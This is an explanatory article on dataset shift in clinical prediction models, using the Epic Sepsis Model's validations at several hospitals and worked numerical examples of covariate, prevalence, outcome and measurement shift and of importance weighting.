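# Dataset shift in clinical prediction models across hospitals and regions: covariate shift and the shifts that change predictions

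## What is dataset shift, and why do prediction models meet it at a new hospital?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that estimates a person's risk of an illness or event from their hospital records. Developers fit the model to the records of past patients. Dataset shift is any difference between those patients and the people on whom doctors later use the model. The two groups can differ in their recorded characteristics, in how often the outcome occurs, or in how those characteristics relate to the outcome. The source site is the place that supplied the records, and the target site is where doctors use the model. These sites are often far apart, because a software company can build a model on data from a few hospitals and supply it to hundreds.

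Epic Systems, whose software manages patient records at more than half of US hospitals, did this with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores patients throughout their stay and alerts staff when the score is high. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on some 38,000 hospitalisations at their hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic's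 own documentation gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites.

That looks like a model failing because it moved. The truth is messier, and it takes a few basic ideas to see why.

### What a model takes in and puts out

A prediction model's inputs are features such as age, blood pressure or a laboratory result, together called X. The model estimates P(Y|X), the probability of the outcome Y given those features. Diagnostic models estimate whether a condition is already present, and prognostic models estimate whether it will occur later. The reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models for individual prognosis or diagnosis* gives an example of each. The Wells' score estimates the risk that a patient admitted with a suspected deep vein thrombosis has one, and QRISK3 estimates the risk that a person will develop cardiovascular disease within ten years.

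Epic's first model was a penalised logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability and uses a penalty to keep the weights small. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) lists its inputs as demographic details, other illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. Its output is a whole number from 0 to 100.

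### Sensitivity, specificity, AUROC and calibration

To see how researchers score such a model, suppose the hospital applies it to ten patients and raises an alert for each one with a predicted risk of 50% or more.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Alert? | Developed sepsis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | yes | yes |
| B | 80% | yes | yes |
| C | 60% | yes | no |
| D | 50% | yes | yes |
| E | 40% | no | no |
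| F | 30% | no | yes |
| G | 20% | no | no |
| H | 15% | no | no |
| I | 10% | no | no |
| J | 5% | no | no |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags, here three of four, or 75%. Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom it does not flag, here five of six, or 83%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, here three of four. Changing the threshold can change all three.

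The AUROC measures discrimination, the model's ability to rank patients who had sepsis above those who did not, and it doesn't depend on a threshold. Pairing each of the four patients who had sepsis with each of the six who did not gives 24 pairs. The patient with sepsis has the higher predicted risk in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875.

Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The ten risks add up to 4.0 expected cases, and four patients had sepsis, so the model is right on average, though ten patients are far too few to judge by. Halving every predicted risk leaves the order of the patients and the AUROC of 0.875 unchanged, but the model then predicts two cases instead of four, and nobody reaches the alert threshold. Wan, Caffo and Vedula (2022) note in *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* that the ROC curve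 depends only on the ranks of the predictions. A model can therefore keep its AUROC at a new hospital while giving every patient there the wrong risk. The AUROC can also change for reasons unrelated to wrong predictions, such as a change in case mix, the make-up of a site's patient population.

### Internal and external validation

Internal validation tests a model on patients from the same source as its training data, often a group held back from training. External validation tests it on patients from another place or time.

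Internal validation is good at catching overfitting, where a model has learned chance patterns in its training records. Training on more data fixes this problem. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) demonstrate overfitting in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, using data on 20,207 trauma patients and models with 14 predictors, ten of which were pure noise. When they fitted models to small samples and scored each one on its own training patients, the AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1. A model fitted to all the patients scored 0.815.

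Collecting more data from the same hospital does not fix dataset shift, and a held-out test set cannot reveal it. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) explain in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* that a random split draws both parts from one population, so there is no shift between them. They add that even an independent dataset is an imperfect check, since patients with severe symptoms may be hard to recruit everywhere and so be underrepresented in both datasets. Collins and colleagues dislike the phrase "validated model" because they expect performance to vary between places and periods, and think that nobody can prove a model permanently valid.

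### What later evaluations of the Epic model found

The 2021 Michigan study was an external validation, but it differed from Epic's own analysis in more than the hospital. Singh told the University of Michigan that Epic had defined sepsis as whatever hospitals billed as sepsis, and had timed its onset by when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh thought Epic had asked a less useful question, but he did not think its analysis was wrong.

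In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic instead objected that the researchers had picked a low alert threshold and skipped the tuning that hospitals do before deployment. The choice of threshold affects the alerts but not the AUC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of hospitalisations but still missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

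The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a second study at the same hospital, covering 77,000 adults, in which the model's measured accuracy depended heavily on which predictions were counted. With predictions from the whole stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% with only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. This spread within one hospital is wider than the gap between Epic's figure and the 2021 one. The researchers suspect that some of the model's inputs reflect doctors' own suspicions of sepsis. Bennett and colleagues, one of whom worked for Epic, had already found a possible sign of this in Colorado. They defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and got an AUROC of 0.73, but the score typically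 crossed their threshold seven hours after staff had first drawn blood for a lactate test, a common step when they suspect sepsis.

A good part of the well-known drop in performance therefore probably comes from definitions and timing. But the model's performance still varies between hospitals when researchers count the same way everywhere. A 2023 study covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. Patel and colleagues obtained the figures for each hospital from the study team, and they range from 0.54 to 0.72. The two hospitals with the most sepsis, about 12% of admissions, had the two lowest values. The model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick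 patient's other problems. That is plausible, but nine hospitals are too few to separate causes that tend to occur together.

Epic's second version, released in 2022, is clearly better. It is built from decision trees, and a hospital can fine-tune it on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. Epic's internal figure was 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the vendor's results and the outside results roughly agree. But a given score still did not mean the same thing at every site. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare, in Atlanta, at 37.

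All four systems had fine-tuned the model first, so we cannot tell from their results how well the untuned version works at a new hospital. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested that version at three Boston-area hospitals in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They got 0.86 when they used only the peak score from each hospitalisation, but 0.62 when they judged the predictions hour by hour, according to whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

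### Why two hospitals differ

In *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) trace the problem to 1961, when Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, which then failed on outside data. They argue that we should normally expect a model to fail at a new site. There are many reasons for this in the way hospitals ordinarily work.

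Patients differ from one hospital to another. Diet, genes, exercise and medication vary with geography, and so do the diseases that result from them. Hospitals also specialise. In Wong and colleagues' study, sepsis occurred in 2.2% of encounters at MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland, and in 7.1% at Oregon Health & Science University, a referral centre for complicated cases.

Hospitals differ in what staff measure, when they measure it, and how they record it. Doctors usually order a test because they suspect something, so the presence of a result is itself informative, but ordering habits vary between hospitals. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria in their first hour without a completed blood count, compared with 10% at Emory. The new Epic model needs that count for a reliable early score. Differences in coding are a less obvious problem. In *Cross-site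 transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model*, a study of kidney injury, six sites used six different sets of codes for the injectable antibiotic vancomycin, and only the training site's coding gave the model a usable signal.

An outcome's meaning may also change while its name stays the same, as with sepsis. In *Prolonged Length of Stay After Lung Resection*, a "long stay" meant more than four days at both hospitals, but one dataset counted from the end of the operation, and the starting point was not documented in the other. Discharge rules, bed management and family support can also determine whether a patient goes home on day four or day five.

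Treatment also matters, because a model learns what happens to patients under the care they received. Lasko and colleagues describe a 1997 model of death from pneumonia. In its data, patients with asthma were more likely than others to survive because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that didn't do this would presumably see a very different death rate among patients with identical records.

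### The joint distribution and its two factorisations

All these differences affect the model only through the data. The joint distribution P(X,Y) describes how often each combination of features X and outcome Y occurs, and dataset shift is any difference in P(X,Y) between source and target.

Take a model with one feature, fever. Of 1,000 patients at the source hospital, 200 have a fever, and 60 of those have sepsis. Of the 800 without a fever, 40 have sepsis. The joint probability of fever and sepsis is 60 in 1,000, or 0.06, and there are two ways to build it up:

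- P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X): the share with fever, times the risk of sepsis given fever, or 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06.
- P(X,Y) = P(Y) P(X|Y): the share with sepsis, times the frequency of fever among them, or 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06.

Both factorizations always hold mathematically. They are useful because a change in the world often alters one factor but not the other. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, relate this to the direction of causation, because how common a cause is should not affect how it produces its effect. A melanoma causes the look of the skin lesion in a photograph, so if melanoma becomes more common, we would expect P(Y) to change and P(X|Y) to stay the same.

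If two other hospitals use the fever model, it assigns a risk of 30% to anyone with a fever and 5% to anyone without.

| | Source | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with fever | 20% | 40% | 22% |
| Patients with sepsis | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| Fever among patients with sepsis | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| True risk with fever | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| True risk without fever | 5% | 5% | 8% |

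Hospital B has twice as many feverish patients as the source hospital, but every prediction there is still correct. Researchers call this covariate shift. At hospital C, the patients look almost the same as at the source, but sepsis is more common for reasons that fever does not capture, so every prediction is too low. This is called prevalence shift. Someone who compared only the patients' features would have worried about hospital B but not hospital C.

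*Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues, 2026) compared three intensive-care datasets. Depending on the pair compared, between 18 and 29 of 48 time-varying measurements differed significantly on every summary statistic. These counts don't show which differences make a model's predictions worse. In *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders*, models generally did worse at sites other than their own. Patients' features differed between sites, but correcting for this barely helped. Why do some large differences between hospitals leave a model working well, while some small ones ruin it?

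## What kinds of dataset shift are there in health data?

Most researchers classify dataset shifts by which part of the joint distribution P(X,Y) has changed. The names for these types of shift come mainly from machine learning rather than medicine, and for years different authors used the same name for different things.

### How the classification developed

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) traces the term covariate shift to a 2000 paper by the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira. "Covariates" is another word for features. Shimodaira wrote q0(x) for the density of the features in the observed data and q1(x) for their density in the data used to evaluate the predictions. Covariate shift occurs when the two densities differ, and Shimodaira aimed to work out how to weight the training records when that happens.

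A machine-learning workshop in 2006 led to a book three years later. Its editors, Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, made covariate shift a special case of dataset shift, the one in which P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not. In the opening chapter, Amos Storkey lists six reasons for dataset shift:

- **Simple covariate shift:** only the distribution of the features changes.
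- **Prior probability shift:** only the distribution of the outcome changes.
- **Sample selection bias:** some people are less likely than others to enter the training data, for reasons connected with the outcome.
- **Imbalanced data:** developers discard records of the common class on purpose, so that a rare disease makes up more of the training data.
- **Domain shift:** the way of measuring or describing something changes.
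- **Source component shift:** the data come from several sources, and the contribution of each one changes. A ward's pneumonia cases, for example, may be a mixture of bacterial and viral infections.

Storkey drew a causal diagram for each item on the list, because the right correction depends on how the data came about. But the list mixes kinds of change, such as covariate shift, with causes of change, such as sample selection.

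In a 2012 review, Moreno-Torres and colleagues separated the kinds of dataset shift from their causes. They had found six other names for dataset shift in the literature, along with contradictory definitions of covariate shift. One paper gave two definitions that were not equivalent, and another, by Cieslak and Chawla, used the term for a change in P(Y|X), which the usual definition holds fixed. The review settled on covariate shift, prior probability shift and concept shift, the last of which the 2009 book had left out, and moved selection bias to a separate list of causes. It also tied each definition to whether the features cause the outcome or the outcome causes the features.

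In 2014 Meelis Kull and Peter Flach extended the scheme in *Patterns of dataset shift*. Wan and colleagues describe their list as exhaustive, but went back to three basic types and treated everything else as a cause or a combination of them.

### Covariate, prevalence, outcome and measurement shift

Most dataset shift between hospitals falls into four types. The first two examples in this table come from *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2025), and the other two from *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026).

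| Type | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each set of features is | The risk given the features | A model of ten-year cardiovascular risk, based on age and diabetes, moves from general practice to a diabetes clinic |
| Prevalence shift (prior probability or label shift) | How common the outcome is | The features of people with the outcome, and of people without it | A model that detects strokes on brain scans moves from a general hospital to a stroke centre |
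| Outcome shift (concept shift) | The risk given the features | Nothing else has to, though strict definitions also hold the features fixed | Doctors adopt a new treatment protocol, and patients with the same features now fare differently |
| Measurement shift (domain shift) | How staff or machines record a state of health | How the true state relates to the outcome | Staff measure body mass index (BMI) at one site, and patients report their own at the other |

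Storkey explains covariate shift with a model that uses a person's recent smoking habits to predict whether they will get lung cancer within five years. A public smoking ban may change how much people smoke. But passive smoking aside, other people's habits don't affect the risk of someone whose own habits stay the same, so the model's prediction for that person is still right.

Prevalence shift is harder to separate from outcome shift, because it also changes P(Y|X). At hospital C in the fever example, it raised the risk for a feverish patient from 30% to 40%. The difference is that under a pure prevalence shift the risks change in a very orderly way. Bayes' rule in its odds form shows why:

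P(Y=1|X) / P(Y=0|X) = [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)] × [P(X|Y=1) / P(X|Y=0)]

The last bracket measures how much more common these features are in people with the outcome than in people without it. A prevalence shift doesn't change this ratio. It changes only the overall odds, so every patient's odds are multiplied by the same number. At hospital C, the overall odds of sepsis rose from 10:90 to 15:85, a factor of 1.59. Multiplying a feverish patient's odds of 30:70 by 1.59 gives a risk of 40%, and the same factor raises the risk without fever from 5% to 8%. This one factor corrects the whole model, but outcome shifts in general can't be corrected this way, because a new treatment, for example, might help older patients a great deal and younger ones not at all.

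Prior probability shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays fixed, as Moreno-Torres and colleagues state in their numbered definition. Their closing summary mistakenly gives the condition as a fixed P(Y|X), and Wan and colleagues attribute the same wrong condition to earlier authors in general. If P(Y) changes while P(Y|X) stays fixed, then P(X) must have changed, which is a covariate shift.

For measurement shift, Storkey assumes an unobserved true value x0 that is recorded as x = f(x0), where the function f differs between sites. Suppose patients at one site understate their weight, so that someone who reports a BMI of 29 really has a BMI of 31 and the disease risk that goes with it. The relation between recorded body mass and disease then changes, even though the relation between true body mass and disease does not. Because a model uses only the recorded values, a measurement shift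 can look just like an outcome shift in the data.

### How selection produces several types at once

Not everyone gets into a dataset. Let s = 1 mean that a person's record enters the training data. The risk that a model learns from the selected records is

P(Y|X, s=1) = P(Y|X) × P(s=1|X,Y) / P(s=1|X).

If selection depends only on the recorded features, the two selection terms are equal and cancel. The model learns the right risks from an unusual mix of people, which is covariate shift. If selection depends only on the outcome, as when researchers recruit equal numbers of sick and healthy people, the result is prevalence shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues note that selection unrelated to the features or the outcome causes no shift, and that selection related to both can cause any of the types.

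Dockès and colleagues use simulated scans to show that the reason some scans are missing from a dataset can determine whether the result is covariate shift. A model has to estimate a tumour's volume from the brightness of the image, which is the sum of the tumour's volume, the dose of contrast agent (a dye that makes tissue show up) and some noise. In one version, the researchers discard images based on how they look. P(Y|X) stays the same, so this is covariate shift. In another version, patients who received a low dose are less likely to enter the dataset. A given brightness in the training data then tends to reflect more dye and less tumour than it does among patients generally, so a model that doesn't know the dose will underestimate tumours in the wider population.

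Butler and colleagues give an example involving hospital admission, in which a model predicts readmission for heart failure and uses severe asthma as a feature. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that of 1,000 people with heart failure, 200 have it severely and 100 have severe asthma. If the two are independent, 20 people have both. A hospital admits only the 280 people with severe heart failure, severe asthma or both. Of the 100 patients with severe asthma, 20 have severe heart failure. All 180 patients without severe asthma have severe heart failure, because they would not have been admitted otherwise. A model trained at this hospital would learn to treat severe asthma as protective against severe heart failure.

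At a hospital that admits all 1,000, the share with severe heart failure is 20% with or without asthma. Epidemiologists call the false association at the strict hospital Berkson's bias. The 1997 pneumonia model also made asthma look protective, but that was because patients with asthma got better treatment, whereas this association would appear even if every patient received identical care. The admission rule alone changes P(X), P(Y), P(Y|X) and P(X|Y). Asthma affects 36% of patients at the strict hospital and 10% at the other, while severe heart failure affects 71% and 20%.

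### Connecting the types to epidemiology

Clinical researchers had been studying the same failures for decades using different terms. They call a model reproducible if it works on new patients from the same population, and transportable if it works in a different but related population or on data collected by different methods. They also distinguish kinds of transportability by what changes: the period, the place, the method of measurement, the range of disease severity or the length of follow-up.

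Wan and colleagues connect the two vocabularies by following the steps through which researchers create a dataset. Researchers set eligibility rules and sample from the patients who meet them. Staff then measure the sampled patients, and some of the measurements go missing. A difference between sites at any step can cause a shift. Differences in eligibility rules or sampling change the case mix, which machine-learning researchers would call source component shift or selection bias. Differences in measurement produce domain shift.

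Epidemiologists also have finer distinctions for some of these problems, and methods to go with them. For example, a difference in the distribution of blood pressure between two hospitals doesn't by itself show what went wrong. An epidemiologist would ask whether the measurement error is *differential*, meaning that it varies with the outcome, as it could if nurses take more careful readings from patients who look ill. Methods exist for correcting some kinds of measurement error, although Wan and colleagues say that this work is less developed for machine-learning models.

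Their definition of covariate shift is looser than the usual one. It includes any change in P(X), even if P(Y|X) also changes, because they think the two often change together. That may be realistic, but it drops the most useful part of the usual definition, the guarantee that a patient with given features has the same risk at both sites.

Wan and colleagues use selection diagrams, which Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim devised, to show where sites differ. A selection diagram is a causal graph with one or more extra nodes labelled S. An arrow from A to B means that A influences B, and an arrow from S to a variable means that the mechanism behind that variable differs between sites. The simplest case is ordinary covariate shift, S → X → Y, where the sites differ in their features X, but S can affect the outcome Y only through X. Once X is known, the site gives no further information about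 Y, so P(Y|X) is the same across sites.

The diagram for measurement is more interesting:

S → C → U → X ← X° → Y

If the feature is blood pressure, X° is a patient's true blood pressure, which influences the outcome Y, perhaps a stroke. X is the recorded reading, C is the device, and U is the error the device introduces. S points to C because the hospitals own different devices. No arrow runs from S to X° or Y, so the effect of true blood pressure on stroke is the same at both hospitals.

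The recorded reading is different because two arrows meet at X. A reading of 150 could come from a true pressure of 150 on an accurate device or from 140 on a device that reads high. Once we know the reading, knowing the hospital also helps us infer the device's error, and so the true pressure and the risk of stroke. P(Y|X) therefore differs between the hospitals. If the records include the device, and researchers know how each device errs, they can condition on C, which blocks the path from S. The relation between reading and outcome then carries over between hospitals.

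### Sorting shifts by their source

Butler and colleagues begin with a fictional case in which relying on the usual types of dataset shift leads a team to the wrong fix. A sepsis model fails at a second hospital, where the inputs have a different distribution. The team treats this as covariate shift and tries importance weighting, which gives more weight to training records whose features are more common at the new site. This hardly helps, because the hospitals use different monitoring equipment and the team should have calibrated the measurements.

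They therefore propose grouping shifts by where in the health system they come from.

**Population-level shifts** are changes in the patients, such as their ages, how severe their disease is, or who gets referred. A model built on hospital admissions may give the wrong risks in general practice, where patients tend to be at an earlier stage of disease.

**Exposure, selection and observation-level shifts** come from what institutions do with patients: whom they admit, how they treat them and how they record it. For example, different raters can give the same patient different scores on the Glasgow coma scale, a rating of consciousness, and a software update can change a scanner's output. This group also includes the "Will Rogers" phenomenon in cancer. A more sensitive scan finds small tumours that have spread in patients whom doctors would previously have called early-stage, so doctors move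 those patients to a later stage. They were the sickest patients in the early-stage group but are relatively healthy for the late-stage group, so survival improves in both groups although nobody lives any longer. A model trained before the change that uses cancer stage as a feature would then overestimate the risk of death at every stage.

**Definition-level shifts** are changes in what a recorded term means. When the official criteria for sepsis changed from signs of inflammation to signs of organ failure, a different set of patients counted as having sepsis. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, so records of earlier cases list pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome.

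Butler and colleagues admit that the groups overlap and leave some things out. Recording something differently is especially hard to distinguish from defining it differently, and both fall under measurement shift. But the grouping is practical, because a hospital doesn't need any statistics to find out which scanners and sepsis criteria it uses.

### Causal and anti-causal prediction

Records from a single site can't show which factor of P(X,Y) will stay the same at the next one, but knowledge of causes can help. *On causal and anticausal learning* (Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes causal prediction, where the features cause the outcome, from anti-causal prediction, where the outcome causes the features. The reasoning from the melanoma example applies to both kinds of prediction.

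Van Amsterdam applies the distinction between causal and anti-causal prediction to medicine. Predicting a future heart attack from age and cholesterol is causal. If a new clinic has older patients, age should still affect the heart in the same way, so P(Y|X) should be stable. P(X|Y) will change, since the people who have heart attacks there will also be older. Diagnosing a present heart attack from chest pain and an abnormal heart tracing is anti-causal. In a cardiac centre, a larger share of patients are having heart attacks, but a heart attack still causes the same pain and the same tracing, so P(X|Y) is stable and P(Y|X) changes. A change in the cause therefore produces covariate shift when prediction is causal and prevalence shift when it is anti-causal.

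Sometimes P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) can both change. For example, yellow fingers (X) predict lung cancer (Y) because smoking causes both. If one region has more smokers than another, both conditional distributions can differ between them.

Van Amsterdam tested one consequence of this on published cardiovascular models. The AUROC depends only on the predictions given to people with and without the outcome, so it should be stable when P(X|Y) is. It should therefore vary less between sites for diagnostic models than for prognostic ones. Across 1,170 validation studies of 342 models, the variance of the relative change in AUROC was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. This is the expected direction, but only 16 of the studies concerned diagnostic models, and van Amsterdam acknowledges that equating diagnosis with anti-causal prediction may be too crude.

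Many diagnostic models combine symptoms, which the disease causes, with risk factors such as age. Prognostic models can also use inputs that don't cause the outcome. Butler and colleagues describe a model that predicts severe dementia within two years and uses prescriptions of donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. Doctors prescribe donepezil because of the same decline in the brain that later becomes severe, so a prescription can predict severe dementia without causing it. A model trained in a clinic that reserves the drug for advanced cases will treat a prescription as a sign that severe dementia is close, and will predict it years too early in a clinic that prescribes the drug at the first signs.

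Researchers also disagree about how much the anti-causal direction matters. Wan and colleagues leave it out as less relevant to clinical prediction models, but Moreno-Torres and colleagues use medical diagnosis as their standard example of it. Moreno-Torres and colleagues seem right, because any model that infers a disease from its symptoms is at least partly anti-causal.

However, they go too far in saying that covariate shift appears *only* when the features cause the outcome. In the simulated scans of Dockès and colleagues, the tumour causes the image, but discarding images based on their appearance still produces covariate shift. Causal direction is a good guide to the type of shift when sites differ in how often the cause occurs. It helps less when sites select patients based on their recorded features, or when the mechanism itself differs.

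### Mixed shifts and unrecorded causes

In 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought it rarer for both factors to change at once, and considered such cases "impossible to solve" at the time. In later work on healthcare, however, Wan and colleagues conjecture that the sources of shift occur together more often than not, and Butler and colleagues say the same of the shifts themselves. None of the three groups offers a count, but the later view is more plausible because a hospital with older patients will usually also have different equipment, doctors and referral rules.

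Even textbook examples of one kind of shift tend to involve others. Wan and colleagues illustrate prior probability shift with a rule for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis that researchers developed in secondary care. The rule had lower sensitivity and specificity in primary care, where fewer patients have a thrombosis. A change in prevalence alone cannot lower either measure, because it changes the proportions of people with and without the condition but nothing within either group. Something else must have differed, perhaps how advanced the thromboses were when patients saw a doctor.

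The type of a shift depends on which features the hospital recorded. Suppose that at every site, 60-year-olds who smoke have a 20% risk of a heart attack within ten years, and those who don't smoke have a 10% risk. At the source site 20% of 60-year-olds smoke, and at the target site 50% do. If the model uses age and smoking, this is a covariate shift, and every prediction remains correct. If nobody recorded smoking, the model learns the average risk for 60-year-olds at the source, which is 12%, but the average at the target is 15%. People with the same recorded features then have a different risk at each site, so the same difference in smoking rates counts as an outcome shift.

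In general, with U standing for the unrecorded cause,

P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X,U=u) P(U=u|X), summed over the values u.

P(Y|X) will differ between sites if the second term does, even if biology makes the first term the same everywhere. When U also influences the features, as smoking influences blood tests and lung function, P(X) changes as well. Butler and colleagues call this a confounder shift.

Wan and colleagues describe research on sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The researchers compared the general population with patients whom doctors had referred to sleep clinics. Prediction did not work equally well in the two groups, even when the researchers selected people from the general population who matched the clinic patients on every measured characteristic, because the measurements did not capture all the reasons for referral.

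Recording more features can therefore turn an outcome shift into a covariate shift, but this doesn't always improve predictions. If the hospital itself were recorded as a feature, every difference between two hospitals would be a covariate shift by definition, but this wouldn't help a model predict outcomes at the target hospital, because the source data contain no patients from it. Adding irrelevant features can also create a covariate shift. Patients' postcodes, for example, would create an enormous one between any two regions, even if postcode had nothing to do with the disease once the other features were known.

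### The same shift can affect one model and not another

All of these types describe differences between two datasets, without reference to a model. Researchers who compared health checkup data from Hirosaki and Wakayama, in Japan, instead divided shifts by whether they affect a model's predictions. Under this division, the same shift between two sites can be classified differently for different models.

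Butler and colleagues discuss an example from melanoma detection. Dermatologists often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before photographing it, and some mark far more moles than others. Ink is correlated with melanoma in the training photographs, so a model can score well by looking for ink. That model will miss melanomas at a clinic where dermatologists seldom mark the skin, while a model that relies only on the mole will work as well as before.

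## When does covariate shift harm a model, and when is it harmless?

Under covariate shift, a model that gives everyone the right risk at the source also does so at the target, as the fever model did at hospital B. But real models are approximations, and an approximation that works well for one mix of patients can work poorly for another. In the 2000 paper *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, Shimodaira showed that whether this matters depends on whether the model is correctly specified, meaning that its formula can express the true relation between features and outcome. A model that isn't correctly specified is called misspecified.

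### How a model that is too simple goes wrong

Suppose a model predicts the risk of a surgical complication from age alone. At every hospital the true risk is 10% at age 50, 15% at 65 and 35% at 80. The model must be a straight line, but no straight line passes through all three points, so any fit will be wrong for at least one age. The usual method, least squares, picks the line with the smallest average squared error, and ages with more patients count for more in that average.

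With so many records that chance plays no part, the best lines are these:

| | Age 50 | Age 65 | Age 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 10% | 15% | 35% |
| Share of source patients | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Share of target patients | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Best line for the source | 9% | 19% | 29% |
| Best line for the target | 4% | 19% | 34% |

The source line is off by one percentage point for the largest group of source patients, but it puts the risk of the smallest group, the 80-year-olds, six points too low. At the target, 80-year-olds are the majority, so the mean squared error rises from 9 to 26.5 squared percentage points, although nobody's true risk has changed. More records from the source would not help, because they would lead to the same line.

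A model that also includes age squared fits a curve through all three points. It predicts 10%, 15% and 35% whatever the mix of ages, so the move does not harm it.

### Weighting the training records

Shimodaira's remedy for a misspecified model is to fit it to the source records, but to count each record according to how common such patients are at the target. If p(x) is the density of the features at the source and q(x) is their density at the target, the weight is

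w(x) = q(x) / p(x).

In the surgical example, a 50-year-old's record gets a weight of 10/60, or 0.17, a 65-year-old's gets 1, and an 80-year-old's gets 6. Ordinary maximum likelihood chooses the parameters θ that make the recorded outcomes most probable. The weighted version chooses θ to maximise

Σ w(xᵢ) log f(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ), summed over the source records,

where f is the probability that the model gives to the outcome yᵢ. This works because p(x) × q(x)/p(x) = q(x), so the weighted average over source patients equals the ordinary average over target patients. The same trick works for squared error. Weighting the source records in the example produces the line 4%, 19%, 34%, which is the best line for the target, without using a single outcome from the target.

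Shimodaira proved that for a misspecified model this ratio is the best possible weight when the number of records is very large. The weighted line is still wrong, but its large errors are now for patients who are rare at the target. It gives 50-year-olds a risk of 4% when their true risk is 10%.

### Why a correctly specified model needs no weights

Take patients who all have the same features x. On average, no set of probabilities earns a higher log-likelihood than the true ones. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, sets out why. Writing θ* for the true parameters and θ for any others,

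E[log f(Y|x; θ*)] − E[log f(Y|x; θ)] = KL ≥ 0.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a non-negative measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Since θ* is the best choice at every x, it is also the best choice for any average over x, whether most patients are young or old. Source and target therefore share the same best parameters, so there is no bias for weighting to remove. Weighting does make the estimates noisier, because a few records count heavily. Shimodaira showed that in large samples no weighted fit does better than the unweighted one.

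That left open whether another method could do better, and what happens in samples of limited size. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024) proved that no method beats unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor when the model is correctly specified. They also proved that in some misspecified cases the unweighted fit converges to the wrong parameters, while the weighted fit converges to the right ones.

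Their formula shows that covariate shift can increase error even when the model is correct. Take a linear regression on d features, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at the source. If the spread stays the same at the target but the means move by a vector α, the extra error from estimating the parameters is proportional to (‖α‖² + d)/n, where n is the number of source records. With ten features that each move by one standard deviation, the numerator rises from 10 to 20, so the developers would need twice as many records to keep this extra error at the level it would have had without the shift.

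### What weighting costs

Suppose that a source has 800 low-risk and 200 high-risk records, and the target has the reverse mix. The weights are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for a low-risk record and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for a high-risk one. The 200 high-risk records now carry 80% of the total weight, so a few unusual patients among them can swing the result. Statisticians often express this loss as an effective sample size:

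(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / 3,250 ≈ 308.

A weighted average of these 1,000 records is about as precise as an unweighted average of 308 records, if outcomes vary about equally in the two groups.

If the model estimates a separate risk for each group, the weights do not change its estimates. Every high-risk record has the same weight, so the estimate for high-risk patients is still their observed rate, and it is still calculated from 200 records. Weights matter only when records from one group influence the predictions for another, as when a single straight line is fitted to all patients.

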